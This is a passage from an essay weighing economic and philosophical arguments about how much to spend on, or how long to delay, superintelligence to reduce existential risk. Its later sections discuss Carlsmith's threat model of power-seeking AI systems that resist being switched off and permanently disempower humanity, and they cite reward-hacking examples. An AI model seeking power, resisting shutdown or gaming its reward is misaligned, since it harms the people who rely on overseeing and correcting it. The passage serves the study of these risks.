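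They also argue that longtermists would give up little by supporting only the measures that cost-benefit analysis justifies. Their reasons are that many of the best ways to lower existential risk are also cheap ways to save people now alive, and that further measures tend to remove some of the same risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe, for an overall risk of 1%. If safer laboratories would halve the first chance and better monitoring would halve the second, either measure alone would cut the overall risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point.

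This explains why returns diminish, but Shulman and Thornley made up the figures for illustration and do not estimate how much existential risk would remain under each policy. A longtermist could therefore reasonably dispute their judgment that the two policies would reduce that risk by almost the same amount.

The policies differ most clearly on refuges, shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. A refuge would save few of the people now alive, so it does badly in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should also count citizens' altruistic willingness to pay, meaning what they would pay to uphold their moral commitments. The US Department of Justice set some precedent for this when, in assessing a rule on access to public buildings, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible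 to those who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for refuges, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them.

Longtermists would then have to persuade their fellow citizens. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which prompting people to consider long-term consequences raised the share who judged extinction uniquely bad, compared with near-extinction, from 23% to 50%. They want longtermists to accept whatever amount citizens are willing to pay, and not to press governments for more, even in private.

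On this proposal, the government only has to recognise that some citizens care about future lives, without deciding whether those lives matter. A taxpayer who rejects longtermism can agree to this, just as she might agree to count her neighbours' wish to preserve a wilderness she has no interest in visiting. But the amount spent then depends on how popular longtermism is, regardless of whether it is true.

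Ord disputed the charge of overshooting in an online discussion of the paper. He argued that people with many different moral outlooks can think it especially bad for one generation to bring humanity to an end. Someone might feel, as Edmund Burke did, that the generations form a partnership, and not want to help break it after 10,000 generations. Caring equally about people whenever they live also does not mean that we may demand unlimited sacrifices from those alive today. Many people believe everyone matters equally wherever they were born, and still think there are limits to what a government may force some people to give up for others.

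Ord added that his own proposals were modest. He had suggested raising the world's spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, from less than 0.001% of world income, with 1% as a possible longer-term target. He thought this was close to what Shulman and Thornley wanted, since $400 billion is about 2% of a year's GDP in the United States. One of the two replied that the $400 billion would last a decade, or about 0.2% a year, and that they were objecting only to the argument from the enormous number of expected future lives. The other arguments might not overshoot, but a government can't use them to work out how much an intervention must lower the risk, per billion dollars, to be worth funding.

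Ord is right that longtermists can avoid demanding too much sacrifice without contradicting themselves. Greaves and MacAskill do so by limiting the duty to help future generations to cases where the sacrifice is comparatively minor. But this limit is an additional moral premise, and it doesn't settle how much a government may spend before the sacrifice stops being minor. Governments have good reason to use cost-benefit analysis because it gives a figure for how much to spend.

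### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI on its own. He had earlier modelled how much risk is worth taking for faster growth. Here he assumes that AI will be developed anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer.

Jones starts with Covid, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think that the risk of catastrophe from AI over the next decade is at least that high, so a similar effort might be worthwhile. Jones doesn't put much weight on the comparison, because the pandemic was short and he sees little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. Covid was also already killing people, so they knew the risk was real.

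A more direct argument uses the value of a statistical life, here taken as $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American's share of a year's GDP, about $85,000. If the danger comes within the next ten to twenty years, this could justify spending 5–10% of income every year, before adjusting for how well the spending works.

Economists typically measure the value of a statistical life using risks of around 1 in 10,000. Applying that value to a 1% risk, which is a hundred times larger, is a bold extrapolation. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid the smaller risk may not have $100,000 to avoid the larger one.

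To turn this into an optimal budget, Jones imagines a typical person who divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of T years. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the welfare that consumption brings during the period, δ(x) is the probability of extinction if the person spends x, V is the welfare of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it for coming later. Spending is optimal when one more dollar for safety would cost as much welfare in lost consumption as it gains in extra survival. Jones rearranges this condition as

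s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v.

In this version, s is the share of income spent on safety, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last term, v, is the value of remaining life as a multiple of annual consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and annual consumption is $56,000, v is about 180. If the risk is 1% and η is only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

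The full model also needs an assumption about how the risk responds to money:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones sets α by guessing what share of the removable risk would disappear if society spent an entire year's GDP on safety. In his baseline, the initial risk is 1%, half of it is removable, spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and the danger comes after ten years. He gives no weight to future generations in this baseline.

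The optimal amount in the baseline is 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade. The table shows how this amount changes when Jones alters one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Optimal spending, % of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
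| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| $5 million a life | 8.3 |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5 |

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them and zero in 33%. When he allowed the initial risk to be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the share of runs in which optimal spending was zero fell to 13%.

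The optimum is zero when even the first dollar isn't worth spending. In the baseline, this would happen if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, if money could remove only 10% of the risk, or if a year's GDP would remove only 10% of the removable part. Zero spending is therefore best for someone who thinks the danger is slight or that safety research does little to reduce it.

### A problem with the annual figures

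These percentages are hard to reconcile with the value Jones puts on a life. In the baseline, society spends 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about $134,000 per person, and the risk falls from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, or about a quarter of what society spends on it.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model adds up spending in units of ten years' income. It then values a person's remaining life at 180 of these units, but Jones got 180 by dividing $10 million by one year's consumption. The value would be 18 in ten-year units.

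If we correct for this and keep everything else, the first dollar of safety spending in the baseline returns about 42 cents, so optimal spending is zero. It is also zero in ten of the eleven variations Jones reports, all except the one in which a future generation counts. These figures come from a March 2025 draft. Jones still concludes in the abstract of the published version that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considers.

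The case for large public spending can still be made after the correction, but it depends much more on how far the spending would reduce the risk. In Jones's baseline, spending an entire year's GDP would remove only a quarter of the risk. The first few billion dollars might reduce it at a far higher rate, since the field is small and many of its best projects are still unfunded. Spending 1% of GDP a year for a decade would cost about $8,500 per person. Before discounting, that is worth it if it lowers the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points, about a twelfth of a 1% risk.

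Jones's rough formula gives a smaller budget. If we read its 1.8% as a share of one year's consumption, spread over the whole decade, it comes to about $1,000 per person, or $330 billion for the United States, which is close to the cost of Shulman and Thornley's package. The match may be a coincidence, because both figures depend on guesses about how effective the spending would be. Still, a budget of 0.1% to 0.2% of GDP a year is easier to justify by its benefits to people now alive than one of 8% or 16%. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

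### A planner who looks further ahead

Another economic model gives much larger numbers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) describes a benevolent planner who makes decisions for humanity as AI takes over all economically valuable work. Consumption might grow by 30% a year if the AI's goals match ours, but everyone may die if they don't. With a discount rate of 3% and a fairly low aversion to risk, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Even to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance fifty years later, the planner would give up at least 10%.

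This planner counts future people, because the model adds up welfare over an endless future and extinction brings it to zero from then on. In the main version, the planner cares about average welfare at each date, so the number of people makes no difference. But the consumption of someone alive in 2150 still counts, reduced only by the discount rate. The model therefore can't show by itself that concern for the present generation is enough.

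Future people contribute little to the 87.5%. At a discount rate of 3%, welfare a century from now counts 5% as much as welfare today. If we keep Growiec and Prettner's other assumptions but stop both the sum and the payments after forty years, roughly the remaining life of a middle-aged person, the planner would still give up about 79%. Future people matter more at lower rates. At 0.2%, the lowest rate Growiec and Prettner consider, welfare a century from now counts 82% as much as welfare today.

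The figure is so high mainly because the risk is ten times the one in Jones's baseline, the payment removes it completely, and the people paying are about to become extremely rich. If consumption grows by 30% a year, it recovers from an 87.5% cut in about seven years. Taxpayers who have to fund safety research before any such boom are much less able to pay.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is investing far too little in AI safety. Their result supports this only if we add a premise about tractability, because they estimate what guaranteed safety would be worth. A government can't buy that guarantee, but it can fund research that may or may not lower the risk.

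### Whether this makes longtermism unnecessary

In the discussion of Lifland's post, Alexander defended his view that the danger to people now alive is reason enough to work on existential risk. He argued that someone choosing between helping to prevent the death of everyone she loves and helping to give chickens bigger cages will not need to compare healthy years of life. In the same comment, he said that his own longtermism, such as it is, depends on the idea that human extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. That idea goes beyond the interests of people now alive, but Alexander could still be right that the case for prevention does not need it.

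A critic replied on the same forum that this reasoning covers only extinction. Humanity might instead survive but lose its technology for good. The critic argued that we have to care about humanity's long-term potential to explain why the permanence of such a loss matters.

If AI put the world under a permanent tyranny, people now alive would suffer for the rest of their lives, so they have reason to pay to prevent it. But a calculation that counts only them leaves out the suffering of everyone who comes later. If it relies on the value of a statistical life, it also leaves out much of their own suffering, because that figure prices only the risk of death.

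The objection is a problem for Shulman and Thornley, who treat all of Ord's 10% as the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. Ord's figure covers every way that AI might destroy humanity's long-term potential, including some in which most people survive. If much of the danger from AI comes from outcomes that most people survive, AI work will prevent fewer deaths than their reasoning suggests, even if it lowers existential risk just as much.

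The objection does not undermine the case for funding some work on catastrophic AI risk, since AI could also kill people on a very large scale. It weakens the case for large public spending only where the aim is to prevent outcomes that most people would survive. It matters more to the claim that reducing AI risk should come before other causes, at least when that claim rests on the loss being permanent. Even that claim may not need a premise as strong as longtermism. Another participant pointed out that concern for our grandchildren, or perhaps great-grandchildren, can justify most of the projects longtermists support. Far more people share that concern than accept the argument from the size of the future.

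Another objection is that, even if only present lives count, AI work may not be the cheapest way to save them. One commenter on Lifland's post thought that, given diminishing returns and the fragility of the estimates, there was a good chance that global health charities would save present lives for less money. The commenter agreed that the US government should spend more on existential risk, even if only to protect its own citizens.

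These two opinions are consistent because a donor's standard is much stricter than a government's. According to figures from the same discussion, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would pass a US cost-benefit test at any price up to $16.5 trillion. To save lives more cheaply than the best global health charities, the same reduction would have to cost less than $234 billion. Shulman and Thornley's package costs $4 trillion per percentage point on their cautious estimate and $800 billion on the one they prefer. Both figures are well below the government's limit but above the donor's.

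The AI part of the package might do better than the rest. To match the best health charities, $10 billion of AI work would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 2,300. Greaves and MacAskill estimate a reduction of 1 in 100,000 for each $1 billion, which gives only about a quarter of that, even if the returns don't diminish and the whole benefit comes within the decade. On the same assumptions, their estimate is five times what the cautious government calculation requires. If $10 billion lowered the risk by a whole percentage point, as one of Lifland's commenters supposed, AI work would be more than twenty times as cost-effective as the health charities. Nobody has measured how much the spending would actually lower the risk. The tractability objection therefore doesn't defeat the case for public spending, but it is a serious problem for anyone who claims, on near-term grounds alone, that AI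 risk should come first.

The cost-benefit argument does little to support a long delay to AI development, and neither objection bears directly on such a delay. Shulman and Thornley count very cautious regulation of new technology among the burdens that a strong longtermist policy would impose, because people now alive might miss out on cures for their diseases. A government that values each life saved by safety research at $10 million has to put the same value on each life lost because of a delay.

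## Whether people now alive gain from delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks how long people now alive should wait for a technology that might cure their diseases or kill them all.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation she has only months to live. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century if nothing changes. On this view, we should compare the risk of building superintelligence with the deaths that will happen if we don't build it.

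### The 97% cut-off

Suppose that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, which is roughly the world's life expectancy minus its median age. With it, suppose that medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. At a constant yearly risk, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, or about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

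(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

For the general case, let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. People can expect q₀/m₀ good years without a launch and (1 − x)q₁/m₁ with one. Launching is better when

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

The cut-off therefore depends only on how much longer and better life becomes. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the cut-off falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years are also twice as good, it rises to 67%. If life becomes neither longer nor better, the cut-off is zero.

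Even a cut-off of 33% is more than three times Ord's estimate of the risk from AI. But the cut-off applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. It doesn't justify accepting a 30% risk today if waiting a few years would reduce it to 5%.

### How long to wait

Bostrom next supposes that safety work lowers the risk by a constant fraction g every year. If the risk starts at p₀, then after t years it is p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). Someone alive today can expect to live this many more years if the launch comes at time t:

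E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If people have 40 years left on average, m₀ is 2.5%. If safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, then under the formula the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year of work would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the delay would lose about as many lives as it saved.

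Reducing the risk from 50% to 19% takes nine years, and reducing it from 20% to 19% takes eight months. The wait is shorter if safety work goes faster, because the risk falls sooner. It can also be shorter if the work goes very slowly, because waiting then reduces the risk very little. The wait is longest when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow.

These short waits depend on the assumption of very long lives. If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, then by the same formula it is best to wait until the risk falls to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, that wait is nearly 11 years instead of eight months.

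Discounting future years has a similar effect. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as about 33 years of life now, and one of 40 years counts as 18. The 97% cut-off then drops to 44%. But if life after the launch is much better than life now, discounting is instead a reason to launch sooner.

People may also value extra years less the more they already have. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or ends it. Bostrom represents this with a mild curve based on health economics, in which the value of a life grows with its length to the power of 0.74. On its own, this would lower the cut-off only from 97% to 93%.

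The table shows some of the optimal delays that Bostrom calculates. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it and adds one more.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | none | 14.3 years |
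| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | none | 27.1 years |
| Diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

Most of these delays are modest, and the launches that follow them are still dangerous. With all the assumptions in place and a 50% risk falling by 10% a year, the best plan for existing people is to wait about eight years and then accept a 21% chance that everyone dies. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on specific numbers. The 50% column on the right shows why, since the best delay there moves from none to 29 years and back as the assumptions change.

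### Pausing late, and pausing badly

Bostrom expects safety work to progress faster once researchers have the actual system to study, then slow down as they run out of easy problems. In one of his scenarios, superintelligence becomes possible in five years, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. After that, it falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% from then on. The best pause before launch is about nine months if the initial risk is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%.

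If existing people could also decide how soon the technology arrives, they would do best in both cases to develop it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom's motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The case for a late pause relies on a burst of progress once researchers can work with the finished system. Bostrom argues for this burst but cannot measure it. If it is smaller than he expects, existing people lose less by pausing earlier.

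He also considers what happens if tests can reveal how dangerous the system is. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than to set a date. This only helps if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

Bostrom also lists fourteen ways a real pause could go wrong. It might come too early and make people less willing to pause later, when it matters more. It might exempt national security and push AI development into the military, or drive it to less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent, or require a worldwide system of control that outlasts its purpose.

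Bostrom is more favourable to a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends by itself when competitors catch up, but current leads are only a few months long. A government moratorium could last longer but is more likely to outlive its usefulness, and a strictly enforced international ban carries the most risk of becoming permanent. One reader on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper replied that a pause might have been premature in 2023 but was unlikely to be in 2026. The list gives no probabilities, so it is more useful for designing a pause than for deciding whether to have one.

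### Who gets the extra years

The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, because many of them will die before a later one and those whose lives are hard have less to lose. Bostrom therefore argues that giving priority to the worst off makes the best delay shorter, though he doesn't calculate by how much.

Someone might reply that the young should come first because they have had less life. On one version of this view, years beyond about seventy add little to a life. The best delay would then be significantly longer, since the young could lose their normal span and the old would gain little. Bostrom rejects this view because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. Even now, most old people seem to value their remaining time. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most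 one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health.

He assumes that the worst off would receive the treatments. Another forum reader objected that the calculations are based on everyone living longer, which is far from certain. Suppose only one person in ten gets 1,400 years and the rest still get 40. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is then 176 years, and the cut-off is still 77%. But nine people in ten are risking their lives without gaining any extra years. If they are mostly the poor, priority to the worst off becomes a reason to oppose the launch.

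### Longer lives and richer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones calculated what risk of extinction is worth taking for faster economic growth, and got much lower figures in some versions of his model. He assumed that AI raises growth to 10% a year if nothing goes wrong. The acceptable risk is then 33% with logarithmic utility, a standard way of relating welfare to consumption, and 2% or less with stronger risk aversion.

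The difference comes from how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. At 10% growth, consumption doubles about every seven years, so welfare keeps rising at a steady pace. At the next level of risk aversion that Jones considers, each doubling adds half as much welfare as the last, and all future doublings together add only twice as much as the first.

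Suppose a year of life is worth five times what a person consumes in it. At that level of risk aversion, even unlimited wealth would make the year only a fifth better, so nobody should accept more than a 17% risk of death to get that wealth immediately. Growth would deliver the wealth slowly, and some of it would come from ordinary growth anyway, so the acceptable risk is much smaller. Jones remarks that we need more years to enjoy what we have, rather than a fourth television.

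The answer changes if AI also cures diseases. If it halves death rates, even a person with the strongest risk aversion Jones considers would accept about a 25% risk of dying from AI. Extra consumption adds less and less to a year that is already comfortable, but living longer adds more comfortable years. Someone who wants to live longer cares about the total risk of dying, whether from cancer or from AI.

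Jones's planner decides for society as a whole, so the model doesn't consider existing people separately, as Bostrom's does. But the two models together suggest that the case for accepting a large risk depends much more on longer lives than on greater wealth. It also depends on superintelligence being the only way to extend lives soon. Bostrom says that if we became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years without superintelligence, the best launch date might be 50 years away. One critic objected that he treats this as a side case without estimating how likely it is. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but pointed out that it has been slow so far.

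### Consent and the wish that humanity continue

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Whoever launches superintelligence chooses for everyone, unlike a heart patient who chooses surgery for herself. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he thinks the launch should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. This is a serious objection to acting on the calculation, whatever its result. It doesn't clearly favour a long delay, though, since a delay also imposes a risk of death on people who may not have agreed to it.

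Häggström also objects that the analysis reduces what people want to their own well-being. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Several forum readers added that people want their children to flourish and humanity to continue. Bostrom suggests that concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, because grandparents want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren want an earlier one for their grandparents'. But he considers only relatives who are already alive.

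Bostrom replied on the forum that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance as the whole truth, but regards it as one part of a more plausible view and thinks it worth working out what each part implies. He added that governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations, so a calculation limited to existing people is closer to how they behave than one that counts everyone who might ever live. Häggström had anticipated such a defence and was not satisfied. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, when policymakers may act on it before the other half appears.

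Bostrom is entitled to study one moral view at a time, and he says that his results do not imply any policy. But people now alive can want humanity to continue. A government can count that wish without deciding how much future people matter, in the same way that Shulman and Thornley would count what citizens are willing to pay for refuges.

One reader changed Bostrom's model to show that even modest concern for future generations makes a large difference. The example assumes no discounting and a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. People willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later would then wait about 20 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be 6% instead of 19%.

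The same reader pointed out that, in the simple model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most of us would find the second option monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could continue humanity. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that this does not make the risk acceptable. He also thought that killing people might be morally different from allowing technology to progress. Both answers are reasonable, but they imply that life expectancy cannot settle what anyone is morally permitted to do.

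The model also leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. If a bad outcome were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the 97% cut-off would fall to 49%. Bostrom sets aside digital minds that might matter morally and other possibilities he calls "arcane", though he considers them important.

### Why safety research and delay need different premises

Very long lives increase what people lose from delay, but they also make safety research more valuable. If a successful launch gives everyone 1,400 years, lowering the risk by one percentage point adds 14 years to each person's life expectancy. If the launch adds no years at all, the same reduction adds less than five months. A person who wants superintelligence soon for the sake of people now alive therefore has a strong reason to fund safety research, as long as it doesn't slow the launch.

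For people now alive, a year's delay has to lower the risk much more than safety spending has to in order to be worthwhile. If the risk at launch is 20%, the delay must lower it by about two percentage points to make up for the people who die in the meantime. Safety spending that leaves the pace of development unchanged only has to be worth the money. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, spending $10 billion is worthwhile for Americans now alive if it lowers the risk by 0.002 percentage points.

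Waiting is relatively less harmful if future people count too, because humanity can outlive its present members. The main danger of waiting is then that some other disaster ends humanity first. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) centers on the trade-off between this danger and the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI). If the chance of such a disaster is 0.1% a year, a little more than Ord's estimates imply, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by at least about 0.08 percentage points. That is a twenty-fifth of the reduction needed for existing people to gain from the delay.

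Suppose the death rate in Bostrom's formula is 0.1% instead of 2.5%, and humanity is safe after a successful launch. With the risk falling by 10% a year, the best wait grows from eight months to 29 years if the risk starts at 20%, and from nine years to 38 if it starts at 50%. This assumes that safety work can keep up that pace for decades, which Bostrom doubts.

Safety research can also change when a system is launched. Binder points out that a selfish developer may accept a larger risk than is best for humanity. Publishing a new safety technique could then raise existential risk, by making a system safe enough for the developer to launch while it is still too risky for everyone else. The case for funding safety research is therefore simplest when the research doesn't bring the launch forward.

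Someone who counts only existing people can still support a long delay, but needs other premises, such as that the risk is very high and falls slowly, or that there is little hope of longer lives. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban on advanced AI, think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. If the risk is 99% and safety work makes no progress, never launching is best even in Bostrom's undiscounted model, which counts only existing people.

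## What machines must be able to do for the danger to be real

The arguments for reducing AI risk assume very different levels of machine ability. One requires a system that could outwit all of humanity, while another requires only a program that helps a terrorist make a better weapon. Bostrom's question of when to launch superintelligence arises only if someone can build it. Many people doubt that anyone can, and some conclude that there is no catastrophe to prevent, but the argument about weapons does not depend on superintelligence.

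### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that AI systems might permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He is concerned with what he calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand roughly what they could do if they gained power over people or stopped people from switching them off.

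An APS system need not be superintelligent. Carlsmith says that it need not even match humans at everything, and that many smaller systems working together could count as one. It need not be conscious either, because his definition requires only that we can predict what it does by treating it as a planner.

His argument has six premises. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

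| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | Ability |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Human response |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | Goals |
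| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% | Goals and human response |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | Ability and human response |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Value |

The result is about 5%. Carlsmith published it in April 2021 and had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022, so the original figure is now useful mainly for showing how the argument works. He also warned that it was unstable. When he used low and high guesses for the premises' probabilities, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

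On these numbers, most of the doubt is about what the systems would aim at and how people would respond, rather than what machines will be able to do. If we were certain that APS systems were possible, the result would rise only from 5% to 8%. Someone who gives them a 10% chance gets 0.8%, and Carlsmith thinks that going lower than 10% would be strangely confident.

People could prevent or limit the harm at several points. Companies might find that specialised systems that do not plan can do most of the valuable work. Carlsmith also expects ordinary testing to catch many problems, and "warning shots", or smaller failures, to alert people before a trillion-dollar one. People might recover even from a trillion-dollar failure, which would do about as much damage as six Hurricane Katrinas and fall far short of ending human control.

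### How much power a system would seek

Carlsmith expects AI systems to seek power because power helps with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. A system trying to cure a disease can do more with more computers and money, and can do nothing if someone switches it off. It therefore has a reason to resist being stopped, unlike a leaking nuclear reactor, which may be hard to clean up but has no goals.

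Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this is enough for Carlsmith's argument, which requires many AI systems to seek so much power that humanity permanently loses its own. Hardly any human being wants that much power. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

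The standard examples of systems with the wrong goals are on a much smaller scale. One system, rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that a system trained on text from nearly every field of human knowledge would make such crude mistakes. He asked GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave the right moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because what a model says about an imaginary case may differ from what it does during a long task.

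Thorstad's main point is a good objection to anyone who thinks that power-seeking makes disaster likely, but it does less to weaken the case for funding research. Suppose a reader who agrees with him quarters three of Carlsmith's probabilities, those for the difficulty of building safe systems, trillion-dollar damage and total disempowerment. Carlsmith's overall estimate falls from 5% to 0.08%, or about 0.016% per decade. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, $10 billion of research would be worthwhile if it removed about an eighth of that risk, assuming that disempowerment would kill most people. With Carlsmith's own numbers, removing a five-hundredth would be enough. A sceptic about goals can therefore still support the research, but has to believe that it works very well.

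### A case without agents or goals

In his 2021 essay *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, Alex Flint asks how little a person needs to believe to be concerned about AI. His argument does not rely on agency or goals. It also works whether there is one powerful system or many, and whether progress is gradual or sudden.

Flint observes that every powerful system people have built so far has people among its parts. A court cannot serve a summons without officials, and Google's search engine would stop if nobody maintained its software, data centres and power supply. AI may soon let people build systems without any human parts that influence the future of life on Earth. People can improve machines by trial and error, which they cannot yet do with human minds, so these systems would grow more powerful over years or decades. People would gain power quickly for a period, whether or not they eventually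 lost control of the systems. Existential risk has risen with human power over the past few thousand years, so by default we should expect it to rise again.

Flint then argues that nobody has the problem under control. Companies were introducing machine learning about as fast as ordinary economic incentives would lead them to, which suggested that no one was setting the pace with safety in mind. This is less true in 2026, now that OpenAI has delayed some of its training after a serious incident. But Flint had already acknowledged that a slower pace might only mean that haphazard regulation had been added to haphazard development.

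The argument still assumes very capable machines, since a system with no human parts would have to keep its own power stations running and replace its own chips. In this respect, Flint's machines are more capable than Carlsmith's, which might be excellent at hacking but still rely on people to maintain their data centre. We can weaken the premise, however, because a government that uses AI for most of the work of its army or laboratories also gains power quickly, even if some people remain involved.

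The historical premise is harder to repair because most of the rise in existential risk is recent and comes from a few inventions, such as nuclear weapons. Vaccines also increased human power but made people safer. The trend is a reason to examine any technology that greatly increases human power, but we can infer little from it about how dangerous a particular one will be.

Flint's conclusion is correspondingly weak. He gives no probability of disaster and recommends no particular remedy. He ends by arguing that, with so many things we could do, it would be surprising if none of them helped even a little. That is a reason to look for useful work, but it does not show that any project is worth its cost. To conclude even that some work deserves funding, we need to add a premise about tractability.

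### Misuse and slow damage

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes accidents and misuse from the danger that AI will pursue goals of its own, because these dangers require AI to have different abilities. In cases of misuse, a person who intends to kill gets some of the necessary knowledge from AI. The paper cites researchers who showed that a system built to design medicines could easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Language models might also explain dangerous biology to people who could not have worked it out themselves.

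This argument doesn't need a machine that plans or a superintelligence, but it does assume that a lack of knowledge is much of what stops such people now. To turn a list of molecules into a weapon, someone still has to make the substance and spread it. If the main obstacle is a lack of laboratory skill or materials, a better adviser adds little risk.

Misuse is also less likely to kill everyone than to kill a great many people. This difference matters for the argument from the size of the future, but hardly matters to a government concerned with deaths among its own citizens. Carlsmith left misuse out of his estimate, so rejecting all his premises does not address the risk from misuse.

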